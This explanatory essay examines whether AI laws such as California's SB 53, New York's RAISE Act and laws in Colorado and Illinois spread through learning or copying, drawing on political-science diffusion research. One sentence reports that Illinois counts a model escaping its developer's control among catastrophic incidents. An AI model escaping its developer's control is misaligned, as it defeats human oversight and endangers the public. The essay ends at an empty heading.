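# Do AI laws spread among states and countries by learning or by copying?

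## What counts as learning and what counts as copying?

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Political scientists have studied it in lotteries, welfare benefits, the death penalty and smoking bans. Laws on artificial intelligence are a recent case. Since 2023, bills in American states and in many countries have come to share definitions, numerical thresholds and sometimes whole passages. New York provided an unusually clear example in December 2025. Its legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a safety bill for developers of the most capable AI models, and Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a draft of her own. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) both reported,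 citing people who had read the draft, that it replaced the bill's entire text with a nearly word-for-word copy of a California law, SB 53.

The match shows where the governor's words came from but not why she chose them. She may have judged that California's rules would work, wanted companies on both coasts to follow the same rules, yielded to lobbying, or simply followed a bigger state. Any of these could have produced the same draft.

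### Four mechanisms

Two articles contain most of the vocabulary for telling such reasons apart. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, opened a set of studies on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy. Both articles list learning, emulation, competition and coercion as the ways one government's choice can affect another's. Both also recognize that there may be no diffusion at all, since governments with the same problem may reach the same answer independently.

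Learning means adopting, changing or rejecting a policy because of evidence about its effects elsewhere. Simmons and colleagues describe it as a change in beliefs, and one of the models they use for it is Bayesian updating. A lawmaker begins with some odds that a policy works (W), sees some evidence from another state (E), and revises the odds:

$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(\neg W\mid E)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(\neg W)}\times\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid \neg W)}$$

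Suppose a lawmaker thinks mandatory safety audits are as likely to work as not. Another state passes an audit law, and accidents there fall. If that fall is three times as likely when audits work as when they don't, her odds that audits work rise to three to one. If she knows only that the other state passed the law, her odds should change only to the extent that the state was more likely to pass it if audits work than if they don't. If the state acted for reasons unrelated to the law's effects, it was equally likely to pass the law either way, so she has learned nothing about whether audits work.

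It can be reasonable for a government to follow another's decision, provided the other government knew something relevant. But if the second state to adopt a law merely followed the first, a third state is wrong to count the two adoptions as two pieces of evidence. Economists call the result herd behaviour, and Simmons and colleagues cite financial crises of the 1990s as examples. They also warn that governments can update their beliefs in response to evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

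Emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, means adopting a policy because another government has it, without regard to its effects. They say that lawmakers who imitate focus on the other government, while those who learn focus on the policy itself. In their example, a child who keeps away from a hot burner after watching someone touch it is learning, and a child who jumps off the garage roof because his older brother did is imitating. For an example among countries, Simmons and colleagues cite research on treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, which many developing countries ratified although they lacked the money to carry them out. Ratifying brought them into line with what respectable states were then expected to do.

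Competition means adopting or avoiding a policy so as not to lose business or residents to other jurisdictions. A city is less likely to ban smoking in restaurants if the next town allows it, because diners may go there instead. Shipan and Volden also include cases where governments gain from having the same rule as their neighbours. Braun and Gilardi (2006) list "cooperative interdependence" separately from competition, and that is probably the better name for these cases. A governor who copies a law so that companies face one rule cares about the effect of having matching rules, though an observer can easily mistake this for emulation because the texts are alike.

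Coercion means adopting or dropping a policy under pressure from a more powerful government, such as lawsuits or withheld funds. The threat of losing federal highway money pushed American states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages. Preemption goes further and takes the decision away from states by displacing their law with federal law. In the cities Shipan and Volden studied, state law displaced local rules. In softer forms of coercion, other countries settle on a dominant country's rule, whether or not anyone meant to compel them. Coercion's place on the list of mechanisms is also the least settled. When Gilardi (2016) described the consensus among scholars, he named only learning, emulation and competition.

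Learning and copying are harder to tell apart in a legislature than in theory. Few lawmakers have the staff to study every state's experience, and many look at one or two prominent cases. Simmons and colleagues concede that this hurried learning becomes more like emulation. Shipan and Volden also acknowledge that their own categories overlap, because a neighbouring city that restricts smoking offers a lesson, changes the economics and sets an example at the same time.

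### Political learning

Shipan and Volden's "learning" covers the politics of a policy as well as its results. For AI laws it is better to separate the two, as Gilardi (2010) did in distinguishing a reform's effect on the problem from its effect on the government's electoral prospects. Political learning is drawing lessons about whether a government can pass a policy, defend it or survive it politically. For example, when California enacted its law, the sponsors of the RAISE Act urged New York to sign its own bill. The headline of their New York State Senate release, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, said that California had shown such safeguards to be possible. By then California had shown that a large state with many AI companies could get a safety law past its governor, which is a separate matter from whether the law made anyone safer.

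Political learning is real learning, and a legislator would be foolish to ignore it, but it doesn't show that a policy works. Shipan and Volden could treat wide adoption without repeal as a rough sign of success because health researchers had separately found that antismoking rules worked. They cautioned that where such evidence is thin, it is hard to say what governments are learning from one another.

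### Interest groups, wording and ideas

Interest groups do not need a fifth mechanism, because they can work through any of the four. A trade association may bring a legislator an honest evaluation from another state, warn her that employers will leave, or tell her that every serious state already has such a law. Groups can also use coercion by lobbying a higher level of government. When local smoking rules tightened, the tobacco industry lobbied state governments for laws that barred cities from acting. Groups also write model bills, which are templates for lawmakers to introduce. Finding a model bill behind a statute therefore shows who supplied the wording, but not why the legislature accepted it.

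A state can also adopt another's idea without its wording. It may decide that AI developers should publish safety plans but draft the law from scratch, in which case a comparison of texts would find little. Or it may take the words and change the policy, and Illinois did something close to this in 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning toward the total. New York's amended law has much the same definition, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces almost verbatim to California's. But Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) singles out as a significant step beyond the other two states.

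President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold, so laws that share this number could have taken it from a common source, an earlier text that each drew on, without copying one another. Text reuse, meaning wording that appears in two or more bills, is good evidence of contact or a common source but weak evidence of why lawmakers chose the wording.

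### Why the answer matters

In a 1932 dissent, Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis argued that a single state could act as a laboratory, trying new social and economic policies without risk to the rest of the country. Americans have defended varied state laws on this ground ever since. The argument requires that the laws differ, that somebody measure their effects, and that other legislatures look at the measurements before they act. Federalism alone does not ensure any of this. If ten states enact the same untested text because the first one did, the country has no different version to compare it with, and any drafting mistake in the first law is repeated in the other nine.

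Copying is somewhat more useful than Shipan and Volden suggest. They say that learning leads to good outcomes, whereas simple copying may leave a government with a policy that does not suit it. But drafting a technical statute is expensive, and a legislature with few staff may do better to copy another state's careful text than to rush its own. When statutes share wording, a court's reading of one can also guide people who must obey another.

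Uniformity is another reason to match other states' laws, and the one politicians have given most openly. New York Governor Kathy Hochul praised the law she eventually signed for creating a "unified benchmark" with California, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Illinois lawmakers modelled their bill on the New York and California laws to advance a national standard, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. A company with one set of duties can spend less on lawyers and could spend more on meeting those duties.

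The drawback of copying is that a common standard is hard to raise. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) made this point about New York, where the bill's sponsors wanted California's law to be a floor. It is also unclear how much uniformity copying has produced. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national compliance standard, while Levi and colleagues, lawyers at another firm, see the same Illinois act as an addition to a patchwork.

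### Two families of AI law

The laboratory argument works better for some kinds of law than for others. One kind governs automated decisions about people. A clear example is Colorado's 2026 statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. It applies where software materially influences a decision about someone's schooling, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The developer, which builds the system, must document its intended uses and known limits. The deployer, which uses it on people, must give notice beforehand and, if the decision goes badly for the person, explain within 30 days what part the system played. The person can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. Colorado's earlier law, from 2024, applied its duties to "high-risk" systems, a term the EU AI Act also uses.

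The other family is frontier AI laws, which apply to the few developers of the most capable general models and aim mainly to prevent catastrophic harm. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the law, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks, and all frontier developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The EU AI Act belongs to both families because it regulates high-risk uses and has a chapter on general-purpose models.

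A law on automated decisions works tolerably well as an experiment. Employers and lenders make such decisions constantly, so data on complaints, corrections and reversals could accumulate within a year or two, and a researcher could compare Coloradans with people in neighbouring states. Frontier laws are much harder to learn from. Catastrophes are so rare that a decade without one would be little evidence that a law had prevented it, so lawmakers have to rely on intermediate signs, such as what companies publish and which incidents they report. Researchers also lack an unaffected neighbouring state for comparison. As Lapowsky observes, a state privacy law gives rights only to that state's residents, whereas SB 53 binds the companies themselves, so repeating it in New York adds little beyond a second attorney general who can enforce it. These difficulties weaken the case for varied frontier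 laws and strengthen the case for copying a decent one.

Dates limit what anyone could have learned. For Colorado, Lowenstein Sandler and Morrison Foerster (2026), both law firms, follow the 2024 act from signature through postponement to repeal. Digital Policy Alert, a legislation tracker, shows that the act's successor went from first recorded deliberation to passage in eleven days. For New York, *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025) records the June vote, and IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, covers the final text. New York's entry includes a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill making changes that the governor demanded as a condition of signing. For Illinois, Digital Policy Alert shows a bill that began in January 2025 as an amendment to a predatory-lending statute.

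| Law | Family | Passage | Amendment or repeal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Both | Parliament 13 March 2024; Council 21 May 2024 | Commission proposal to postpone high-risk duties, November 2025 | In force 1 August 2024; first duties 2 February 2025; original date for most high-risk duties 2 August 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Automated decisions | Legislature and governor, May 2024 | Start moved from February to 30 June 2026; repeal signed 14 May 2026 | Never |
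| California SB 53 | Frontier | Legislature 13 September 2025; governor 29 September 2025 | – | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier | Legislature June 2025; governor 19 December 2025 | Chapter amendment, by March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions | Legislature 12 May 2026; governor 14 May 2026 | – | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier | Legislature 29 May 2026; governor 6 July 2026 | Four Senate floor amendments before passage | Developer filings 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |

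A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay Colorado's second start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

When Hochul sent her draft to the legislature, California's law was still some weeks from taking effect. She could have studied its wording, the fight over it and the safety practices that companies already had, but it had no results yet to study. Colorado's 2024 act never produced any results either, although other states could still learn from what became of it. Gilardi points out that the abandonment of a policy can spread between governments just as adoption can.

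## How can a researcher tell learning from copying?

When two neighbouring states pass the same AI law a year apart, the later state may have followed the earlier one. Or the two may be alike, with the same party in power, similar voters and similar industries, so that each would have passed the law without the other. They may also have reacted to the same event, such as a scandal over a hiring tool, or taken their text from a common source. The policy has diffused only in the first case, but the map of adoptions looks the same in all of them.

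*Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi 2016) compares governments under a shared pressure to people who open umbrellas when it starts to rain. Someone who saw only the umbrellas might think the people were imitating one another. Social scientists call the difficulty of telling a shared cause from imitation Galton's problem, after Francis Galton. In the 1880s he objected to a comparison of marriage customs across societies because some of the societies might have inherited their customs from the same ancestors. *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi 2006) uses the name in presenting a theory of how governments' choices depend on one another.

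Learning and copying are also hard to tell apart because both involve one government following another. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, calls this a twin challenge. Researchers have to show that diffusion took place, and then show which mechanism produced it. Political scientists have done much better at the first.

### Models of who adopts, and when

The usual statistical method is event-history analysis, which Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought into the field in 1990 with a study of state lotteries. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, explain how it works. The researcher builds a table with one row for each state in each year, starting when the first state adopts. A row gets a 1 if the state adopted that year and a 0 if it did not, and a state leaves the table once it has adopted.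 The researcher then estimates how the chance of adoption depends on the state's own features and on what other states have already done. A common form is

$$\ln\frac{h_{it}}{1-h_{it}}=\alpha_t+\beta N_{it}+\gamma X_{it}$$

Here $h_{it}$ is the chance that state $i$ adopts in year $t$ if it has not already, $N_{it}$ is the share of its neighbours that have the policy, $X_{it}$ stands for features such as income and ideology, and $\alpha_t$ accounts for the passage of time. When Mallinson and Jansa reran the lottery study with newer data, $\beta$ settled at around 3 before drifting down. When $\beta$ is 3, a state where half the neighbours have lotteries has about four and a half times ($e^{1.5}$) the odds of adopting one as an otherwise identical state where no neighbours do.

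A positive $\beta$ is consistent with almost any explanation. The state may have studied its neighbours' revenues, feared that residents would cross the border to buy tickets, or wanted what the neighbours had. Its neighbours may also resemble it in some way that $X$ leaves out. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) fitted a model of this kind to 602 state laws. When they added measures of voters' opinions and of migration between states, the coefficients on geography and demographics fell by nearly half, which gives an idea of how much omitted variables could matter. The drop is hard to interpret, because similar opinions are a likeness between states, while migrants may carry information from one state to another. DellaVigna and Kim say that their patterns are not causal. They also could not observe whether most of the laws worked, and a researcher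 needs that information to tell whether states responded to results.

Estimates can also be unreliable when few states have adopted a policy. Mallinson and Jansa took 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted and re-estimated the model after each year in which a state adopted. With fewer than about 20 adoptions, the estimated effect of neighbours varied widely. For some policies, the significance tests remained erratic even later. Mallinson and Jansa report that, as reviewers, they sometimes see studies based on only 8 to 12 adoptions. They mention AI policy as a field where it is hard to know how far along the spread is. Only three states have enacted frontier AI laws, so an event-history model of those laws would be nearly useless.

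According to DellaVigna and Kim, the standard database of state policies also leaves out repeals because they are rare. Such a database would count Colorado's 2024 AI Act as an adoption but omit its repeal two years later.

Dyadic models come closer to testing for learning. The researcher makes a row for every ordered pair of states in every year, with one state as the possible receiver of a policy and the other as the possible sender. Gilardi and Füglister (2008), in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, credit the idea to Craig Volden's 2006 study of children's health insurance and illustrate it with invented data on Swiss cantons. In their example, Zurich switches from policy 1 to policy 2 in 2002. The year before, Geneva and Bern already had policy 2 and Schwyz had policy 1. The rows pairing Zurich with Geneva and with Bern get a 1, and the row pairing it with Schwyz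 gets a 0. The table therefore records two imitations, even though Zurich may have looked only at Geneva, only at Bern, or at neither.

Gilardi and Füglister stress that this coding measures growing similarity, so the researcher has to infer influence from the pattern across many pairs. If states move towards senders whose policies worked well more often than towards comparable senders whose policies worked badly, learning is a good explanation. Among tests based on adoption patterns, this one at least uses the relevant evidence, which is how well the senders' policies worked.

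Much then depends on how the researcher measures success. For the cantons' real health-insurance subsidies, Gilardi and Füglister predicted the payment per recipient from local premiums, the use of federal money and the share of residents who received help. The more a canton paid above that prediction, the more successful they rated it. The three factors explained over 90% of the variation in payments, so their measure of success captured only the remaining variation of less than 10%. They also concede that not every canton wanted to be generous.

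Dyadic models can also show imitation where there is none, and *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke 2009) examines this weakness. Suppose every state is moving towards an AI disclosure law, and the early adopters happen to be rich. A state without the law can only become more like a state that has it, so the model will show states following rich states even if each acted alone. Likewise, if early adopters happen to score high on a measure of success, the model will show states following successful ones. Boehmke proposes dropping pairs that already share a policy, because the receiver has nothing to copy. Gilardi and Füglister report that in simulations this made false findings of diffusion much rarer.

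Researchers have often read one indicator as evidence of different mechanisms. Maggetti and Gilardi went through 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and counted what each indicator stood for:

| Indicator | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar position in a network | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Geographic closeness | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Membership of the same bodies | 7 | 14 | 1 |
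| Success of the policy | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of earlier adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Studies used geographic closeness as an indicator of learning ten times and of emulation eleven times, so two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same map. Only 18 of the 47 indicators of learning measured whether the policy had worked. Maggetti and Gilardi argue that a valid measure of learning must include the policy's success, while a measure of emulation must capture how adoption elsewhere makes a policy seem more appropriate. They would prefer researchers to measure one mechanism well rather than several badly.

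### Separate decisions that look connected

In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compare two versions of a two-period model. In both, governments initially know where a policy lies ideologically but not how well it works, which they may learn after the first period. Each government learns only from its own experience in one version, but also from other governments' experiments in the other. The two versions produce such similar patterns that Volden, Ting and Carpenter conclude that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

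A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. An audit law is as likely to work as to fail. In each period it brings a benefit of 4 if it works and a loss of 2 if it fails. It also has an ideological cost $c$, which is small for governments that like such laws and large for those that don't. A government that tries the law can repeal it in the second period if it fails. For any $c$ below 4, a government acting alone expects to gain

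$$\underbrace{\tfrac12(4)+\tfrac12(-2)-c}_{\text{first period}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(4-c)}_{\text{second period}}=3-1.5c$$

Each government therefore tries the law if $c$ is below 2, without looking at what other governments have done. If governments with similar politics also tend to be neighbours, a map will still show a cluster of adoptions. The governments that adopt the law will all keep it if it works and repeal it if it fails, so only good laws will survive.

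When governments can observe one another, a government with $c$ between 2 and 4 still won't adopt an untested law, but will adopt it in the second period if it has worked elsewhere. A government with $c$ between 1 and 2 will also wait if it is sure another will go first, because waiting avoids the first-period risk. In this example, a government that waits for good results before adopting is therefore the best evidence of learning from others, and much stronger evidence than a cluster of like-minded adopters.

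Gilardi wrote in 2010 that Volden and colleagues' view of the evidence might be too gloomy, though he agreed that most of it could not separate learning from the alternatives. Adam's *Simulating policy diffusion through learning* (2016) supported Volden and colleagues' criticism with a computer simulation of 49 imaginary states on a grid, all starting with the less effective of two policies. In one version the states relied on their own experience, and in the other they gave more weight to their neighbours'. Adam found that a researcher who looked only for clusters could wrongly conclude that policies had diffused.

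Adam suggests looking instead for reversals, cases where a government undoes its own decision although its politics have not changed. In his simulation, reversals were characteristic of states that learned from one another. The idea is useful for AI law, given Colorado's repeal, but real governments also reverse themselves because of lawsuits, lobbying and cost, which the simulation did not include.

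### How sensible governments can all be wrong

Learning from others can turn into copying. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another, each with some private evidence. Each person sees what the earlier ones did but not what they knew. An informational cascade begins when it becomes rational for a person to follow the others regardless of their own evidence.

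One example is a group of states deciding whether to pass an audit law. The law has an even chance of working, and passing it is worthwhile only if it works. Each state has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and it flips a coin when all the evidence it has is evenly balanced. In this example, the law does work.

State 1 follows its own evidence. State 2 can infer that evidence from what state 1 did. If its own evidence agrees, it does the same, and if not, it flips a coin. The possible results are:

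$$P(\text{both adopt})=0.7\,(0.7+0.3\times0.5)=0.595$$

$$P(\text{both reject})=0.3\,(0.3+0.7\times0.5)=0.195$$

$$P(\text{they split})=1-0.595-0.195=0.21$$

If states 1 and 2 both adopted the law, state 3 should adopt it even if its own evidence is unfavourable. Two adoptions have a probability of 0.595 if the law works and 0.195 if it doesn't, so the odds that it works are about 3.05 to 1. Unfavourable private evidence multiplies those odds by 0.3/0.7, which still leaves 1.31 to 1. State 4 knows that state 3 would have adopted in any case, so it learns nothing from state 3's decision and faces the same choice. Every later state therefore adopts too. By the same reasoning, two rejections lead every later state to reject the law, even if it works.

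If the first two states split, their decisions cancel out and state 3 is back where state 1 began. The chance that a wrong herd eventually forms is therefore

$$0.195\,(1+0.21+0.21^2+\dots)=\frac{0.195}{1-0.21}\approx0.247$$

The herd is wrong about 25% of the time. A state that ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, so following is sensible but helps only a little. If 21 states instead published their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only when at least 11 of the 21 pieces of evidence were misleading:

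$$\sum_{k=11}^{21}\binom{21}{k}0.3^k\,0.7^{21-k}\approx0.026$$

That is an error rate of about 3%. The states have the same information in both cases, but in the herd most of it never reaches the other states, so the twentieth adoption provides no evidence beyond the first two.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that a slightly better-informed leader can make this worse. If state 1's evidence is a little more reliable than state 2's, state 2 follows at once, and the whole herd depends on one state's judgment. A legislature could start such a herd by assuming that a large state with expert staff must know best.

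But these herds break easily. Suppose someone publishes an unfavourable evaluation that is right only 65% of the time. The odds, which were 3.05 to 1 after two adoptions, fall to about 1.64 to 1, and a state with unfavourable evidence of its own will now reject the law, however many states have joined in the meantime. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' calculations, with private evidence that is right 75% of the time, adding about ten pieces of public evidence over 1,000 decisions raised the chance of ending in the correct herd from 81% to 98%.

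The model leaves out legislative hearings and published analyses, which let later states see some of the earlier states' reasons. It also leaves out the benefit of having the same rule as other states. Where companies want uniform rules, each adoption gives the next state more reason to conform, and a single bad evaluation is less likely to stop the spread.

### Comparing the words

A comparison of texts can reveal contact that a list of adoption dates cannot. Take two invented clauses:

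- A developer shall publish a safety framework before deploying a frontier model
- A large developer shall publish a safety framework before releasing a frontier model

Cosine similarity compares how often each word occurs and ignores the order. The researcher multiplies the matching word counts, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists of counts. "A" occurs three times in each clause, which gives 9, and eight other words occur once in both, so the total is 17:

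$$\frac{17}{\sqrt{18}\,\sqrt{19}}\approx0.92$$

A score of 1 means that two texts use the same words in the same proportions. Comparing only these proportions makes the method fast and good at finding bills on the same subject. But "the developer shall notify the deployer" and "the deployer shall notify the developer" also score 1, although they put the duty on different companies.

Sequence alignment takes word order into account. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) applied the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to match genetic sequences, to about 500,000 state bills. The algorithm looks for the highest-scoring pair of passages, adding points for matching words and subtracting points for mismatches and gaps. The invented clauses have 11 matches, one gap at "large" and one mismatch between "deploying" and "releasing". With 2 points for each match and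 a penalty of 1 for each mismatch or gap, they score $22-1-1=20$, against 24 for the shorter clause matched with itself. A search for exact copies would have found only a seven-word run.

Fuzzy matching allows for small differences in spelling. One version counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other. Here, inserting "large" and its space takes six edits and changing the verb takes five, for a total of 11. The longer clause has 84 characters, so the similarity is $1-11/84$, or about 87%.

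All three methods give the clauses high similarity scores, but the word "large" in one clause might exempt most of the companies the other covers. A high score is therefore a reason to read the two laws side by side. Researchers also have to remove boilerplate, such as the sentence that sets a law's starting date, or they will find links between bills that share nothing else.

A similarity score also can't identify the source of the shared text. Stramp (2014), in *Understanding State Lawmaking*, picked a provision on moving a legal guardianship from one state to another and found matching text in more than a dozen states. A search outside the bills then led him to the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts non-partisan laws for all the states. The states could have taken the text straight from the commission without paying attention to one another, even though the matches looked like a policy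 spreading from legislature to legislature. Shared mistakes are better evidence of the source. If a bill in one state refers by accident to a section number that exists only in another state's code, the drafter almost certainly had the other state's text at hand.

### Experiments and paper trails

An experiment can test whether officials respond to results. The researcher sends legislators a description of another state's law and randomly assigns them to three groups. One group also reads that the law worked, another also reads that six other states have it, and the third gets only the description. Suppose 30% of the third group asks for more information. If the share is 45% in the group told that the law worked and 30% in the group told about the six states, the legislators are responding to results. Because the groups were assigned at random, similarities between states cannot explain the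 difference.

An experiment can show that officials are able to learn without showing that they did so when they passed a particular law. A legislator who asks for information takes none of the risk she may take in voting for a law. The researcher also hands her evidence that in practice she would have to look for, or hear about from somebody with an interest in the outcome.

The best evidence about a particular law usually comes from its drafts, amendments, committee reports, testimony and letters. The researcher puts these in order of date and checks which explanation they fit. If lawmakers learned, somebody should have described results from elsewhere before the text changed, and the change should fit those results. If they yielded to pressure, a threat should come before the change. Competition should show up as worry about employers leaving, and emulation as talk of which states already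 have the law.

Politicians' stated reasons are somewhat suspect, since few will say that they copied a bill because California had it. A change to a draft the week after a company sends a letter is better evidence than a speech about careful study. Missing records are harder to interpret, because lawmakers settle a lot in private conversation. A well-documented case from Colorado can establish what happened there, but not what usually happens.

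### Four checks for the AI laws

AI laws are too few and too new for most of the statistical methods, so researchers have to rely mainly on dates, texts and records. Four questions help sort the evidence in each case.

1. What results could the adopter have seen? A legislature that voted before another state's law took effect cannot have learned from that law's effects. It may still have learned about the politics, or used evidence from older laws on related problems. If results did exist, the record should show that somebody in the legislature knew of them.

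2. What did the adopter change, and why? A change that repairs a fault exposed elsewhere is strong evidence of learning. A change that only removes a duty after companies object may be political learning, or simply a concession. Unchanged text, like that of Hochul's draft, leaves the motive open.

3. Who supplied the text? The words may have come from another statute, a model bill, a company or the legislature's own staff. It also matters whether the supplier brought evidence with the draft.

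4. Does a common source or outside pressure explain the likeness? Two laws that share only a number, like the 10²⁶ threshold, may both have taken it from an earlier text. Wording that the two laws share but the earlier text lacks is better evidence that one drafter used the other's law, or that both used some further text. For pressure, the researcher should compare the dates of lawsuits and funding threats with the dates on which the text changed.

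## What did research on earlier laws find?

Older policies are a better test than AI laws of whether governments learn, because they ran long enough to produce results. American states spent years watching one another's children's health insurance programmes, and cities adopted smoking restrictions over a period of 25 years. In other cases, researchers gave officials the evidence and later checked whether anything had changed.

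### States and cities that followed others

Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program in 1997 for children whose families earned too much for Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people, but could not afford private insurance. States designed their own versions and kept adjusting them. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) compared pairs of states to track these changes from 1998 to 2001, and found strong evidence that states were more likely to follow successful programmes than failing ones. Volden calls this "emulating", but following a state because its programme worked is a form of learning.

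Success mattered more for changes that cut a programme's costs than for changes that raised them, and more when legislatures made the change than when administrative agencies did. The second finding is a little surprising, since the specialists work in the agencies. Perhaps legislators needed a successful example to defend a cut in public, in which case part of what they learned was political.

States also tended to follow others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbours. A government that wants to know how a policy will work at home has good reason to look at similar places. But similar states may also make the same change without looking at one another, and Boehmke later showed that a common trend can look like imitation in models of paired states. Volden's result is still among the best evidence for learning, because he looked at how well the programmes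 worked.

Shipan and Volden studied city smoking rules from 1975 to 2000 and tested learning, imitation, competition and coercion in one statistical model, which few researchers have done. They covered three types of rule: restrictions on smoking in government buildings, restrictions in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to cigarettes. As a sign of learning, they used the share of the state's population living in places that already had the rule. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest larger city in the same state had it. For Toledo, Ohio, that city was Cleveland, although Detroit is closer. For competition, they counted the people in cities within about ten miles that lacked the rule, relative to the city's own population. Coercion meant a state law, especially one that barred cities from acting.

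The table shows how each of these changed a city's odds of adopting a rule in a given year. Shipan and Volden report the figures in the first column, and the other figures are calculated from their coefficients.

| Change in the city's situation | Tested alone | Tested with the other mechanisms | The same, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: the rule covers 10 more percentage points of the state's population | +49% | +38% | +28% |
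| Imitation: the nearest larger city has the rule | about +200% | +58% | +28% |
| Competition: one standard deviation more exposure to cities without the rule | −33% | −26% | −21% |
| Coercion: the state bars local rules | −94% | −94% | −94% |

Most of imitation's apparent effect, a tripling of the odds when a larger neighbour has the rule, disappears when the model includes the other mechanisms. This is mainly because larger neighbours often had the rule in states where many other cities had it too. Imitation's effect also fades quickly. After two years its coefficient has fallen by nearly half and is barely distinguishable from zero, while those for learning and competition have fallen by less than a quarter.

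Small cities imitated the most. A larger neighbour's rule raised the odds of adoption by 59% in a city of 50,000 people and by 34% in a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Learning had a stronger effect in larger cities. Each additional percentage point of the state's population under a rule raised the odds by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. Shipan and Volden attribute the stronger learning effect to large cities' more professional governments, which are better able to study what others have done.

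The weak point is the measure of learning, which counts the people living under a rule. That count shows how much a city could have learned, not what it learned. It would be the same if a council only wanted to do what the rest of the state was doing. Maggetti and Gilardi found that researchers had used the number of earlier adopters more often as a sign of emulation than of learning.

Shipan and Volden's results partly address the concern that their measure of learning captured only a wish to follow others. If it had, its effect should probably have faded over time, as the effect of imitating a larger neighbour did, and small cities should have shown it most. Neither happened. But pressure to conform can also last for years, and it may grow as more of the state adopts a rule. The results are good evidence that cities responded to more than a larger neighbour's example, but weaker evidence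 that they responded to the rules' effects.

### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing who received the evidence. In 2016 they invited 881 Brazilian mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Another 937 mayors there were not invited. A presenter described several trials in which such letters had improved payment, and the mayors took home a printed summary.

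Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their governments were sending the letters. About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group were. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. That is a large effect for a 45-minute session, but only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. If the invitation made no difference to those who stayed away, the gain across all the invited municipalities was about 4 points.

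In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues let 764 officials from 579 municipalities buy the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials paid with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36 by the researchers' estimate. They paid more for large studies than for small ones, and the large studies changed their beliefs more. They did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, although a programme that works in Michigan might not work in rural Brazil. About a quarter of the officials did not change their beliefs at all.

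The tax-letter experiment is the clearest demonstration that information about results can change what a government does. But it does not fully isolate the effect of that information, because mayors at the session also learned that the letters existed and were reminded that unpaid taxes were a problem. Hjort and colleagues argue that the evidence caused the change. A third of the uninvited municipalities already used the letters, so the idea was not new, and mayors who attended did not adopt another common policy for collecting taxes. The researchers concede, however, that a bare recommendation might have worked as well, and a mayor who follows a trusted organization's advice without weighing the evidence has not learned from results.

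The letters were also an easy case because they are cheap, hardly anyone objects to them, and a Brazilian mayor has considerable power to act alone. An American state bill usually has to pass two chambers and get past a governor, with affected companies lobbying at each stage. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would have as much effect on costlier policies. They also ask why mayors who valued research had not already found it.

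### Cities that ignored their own trials

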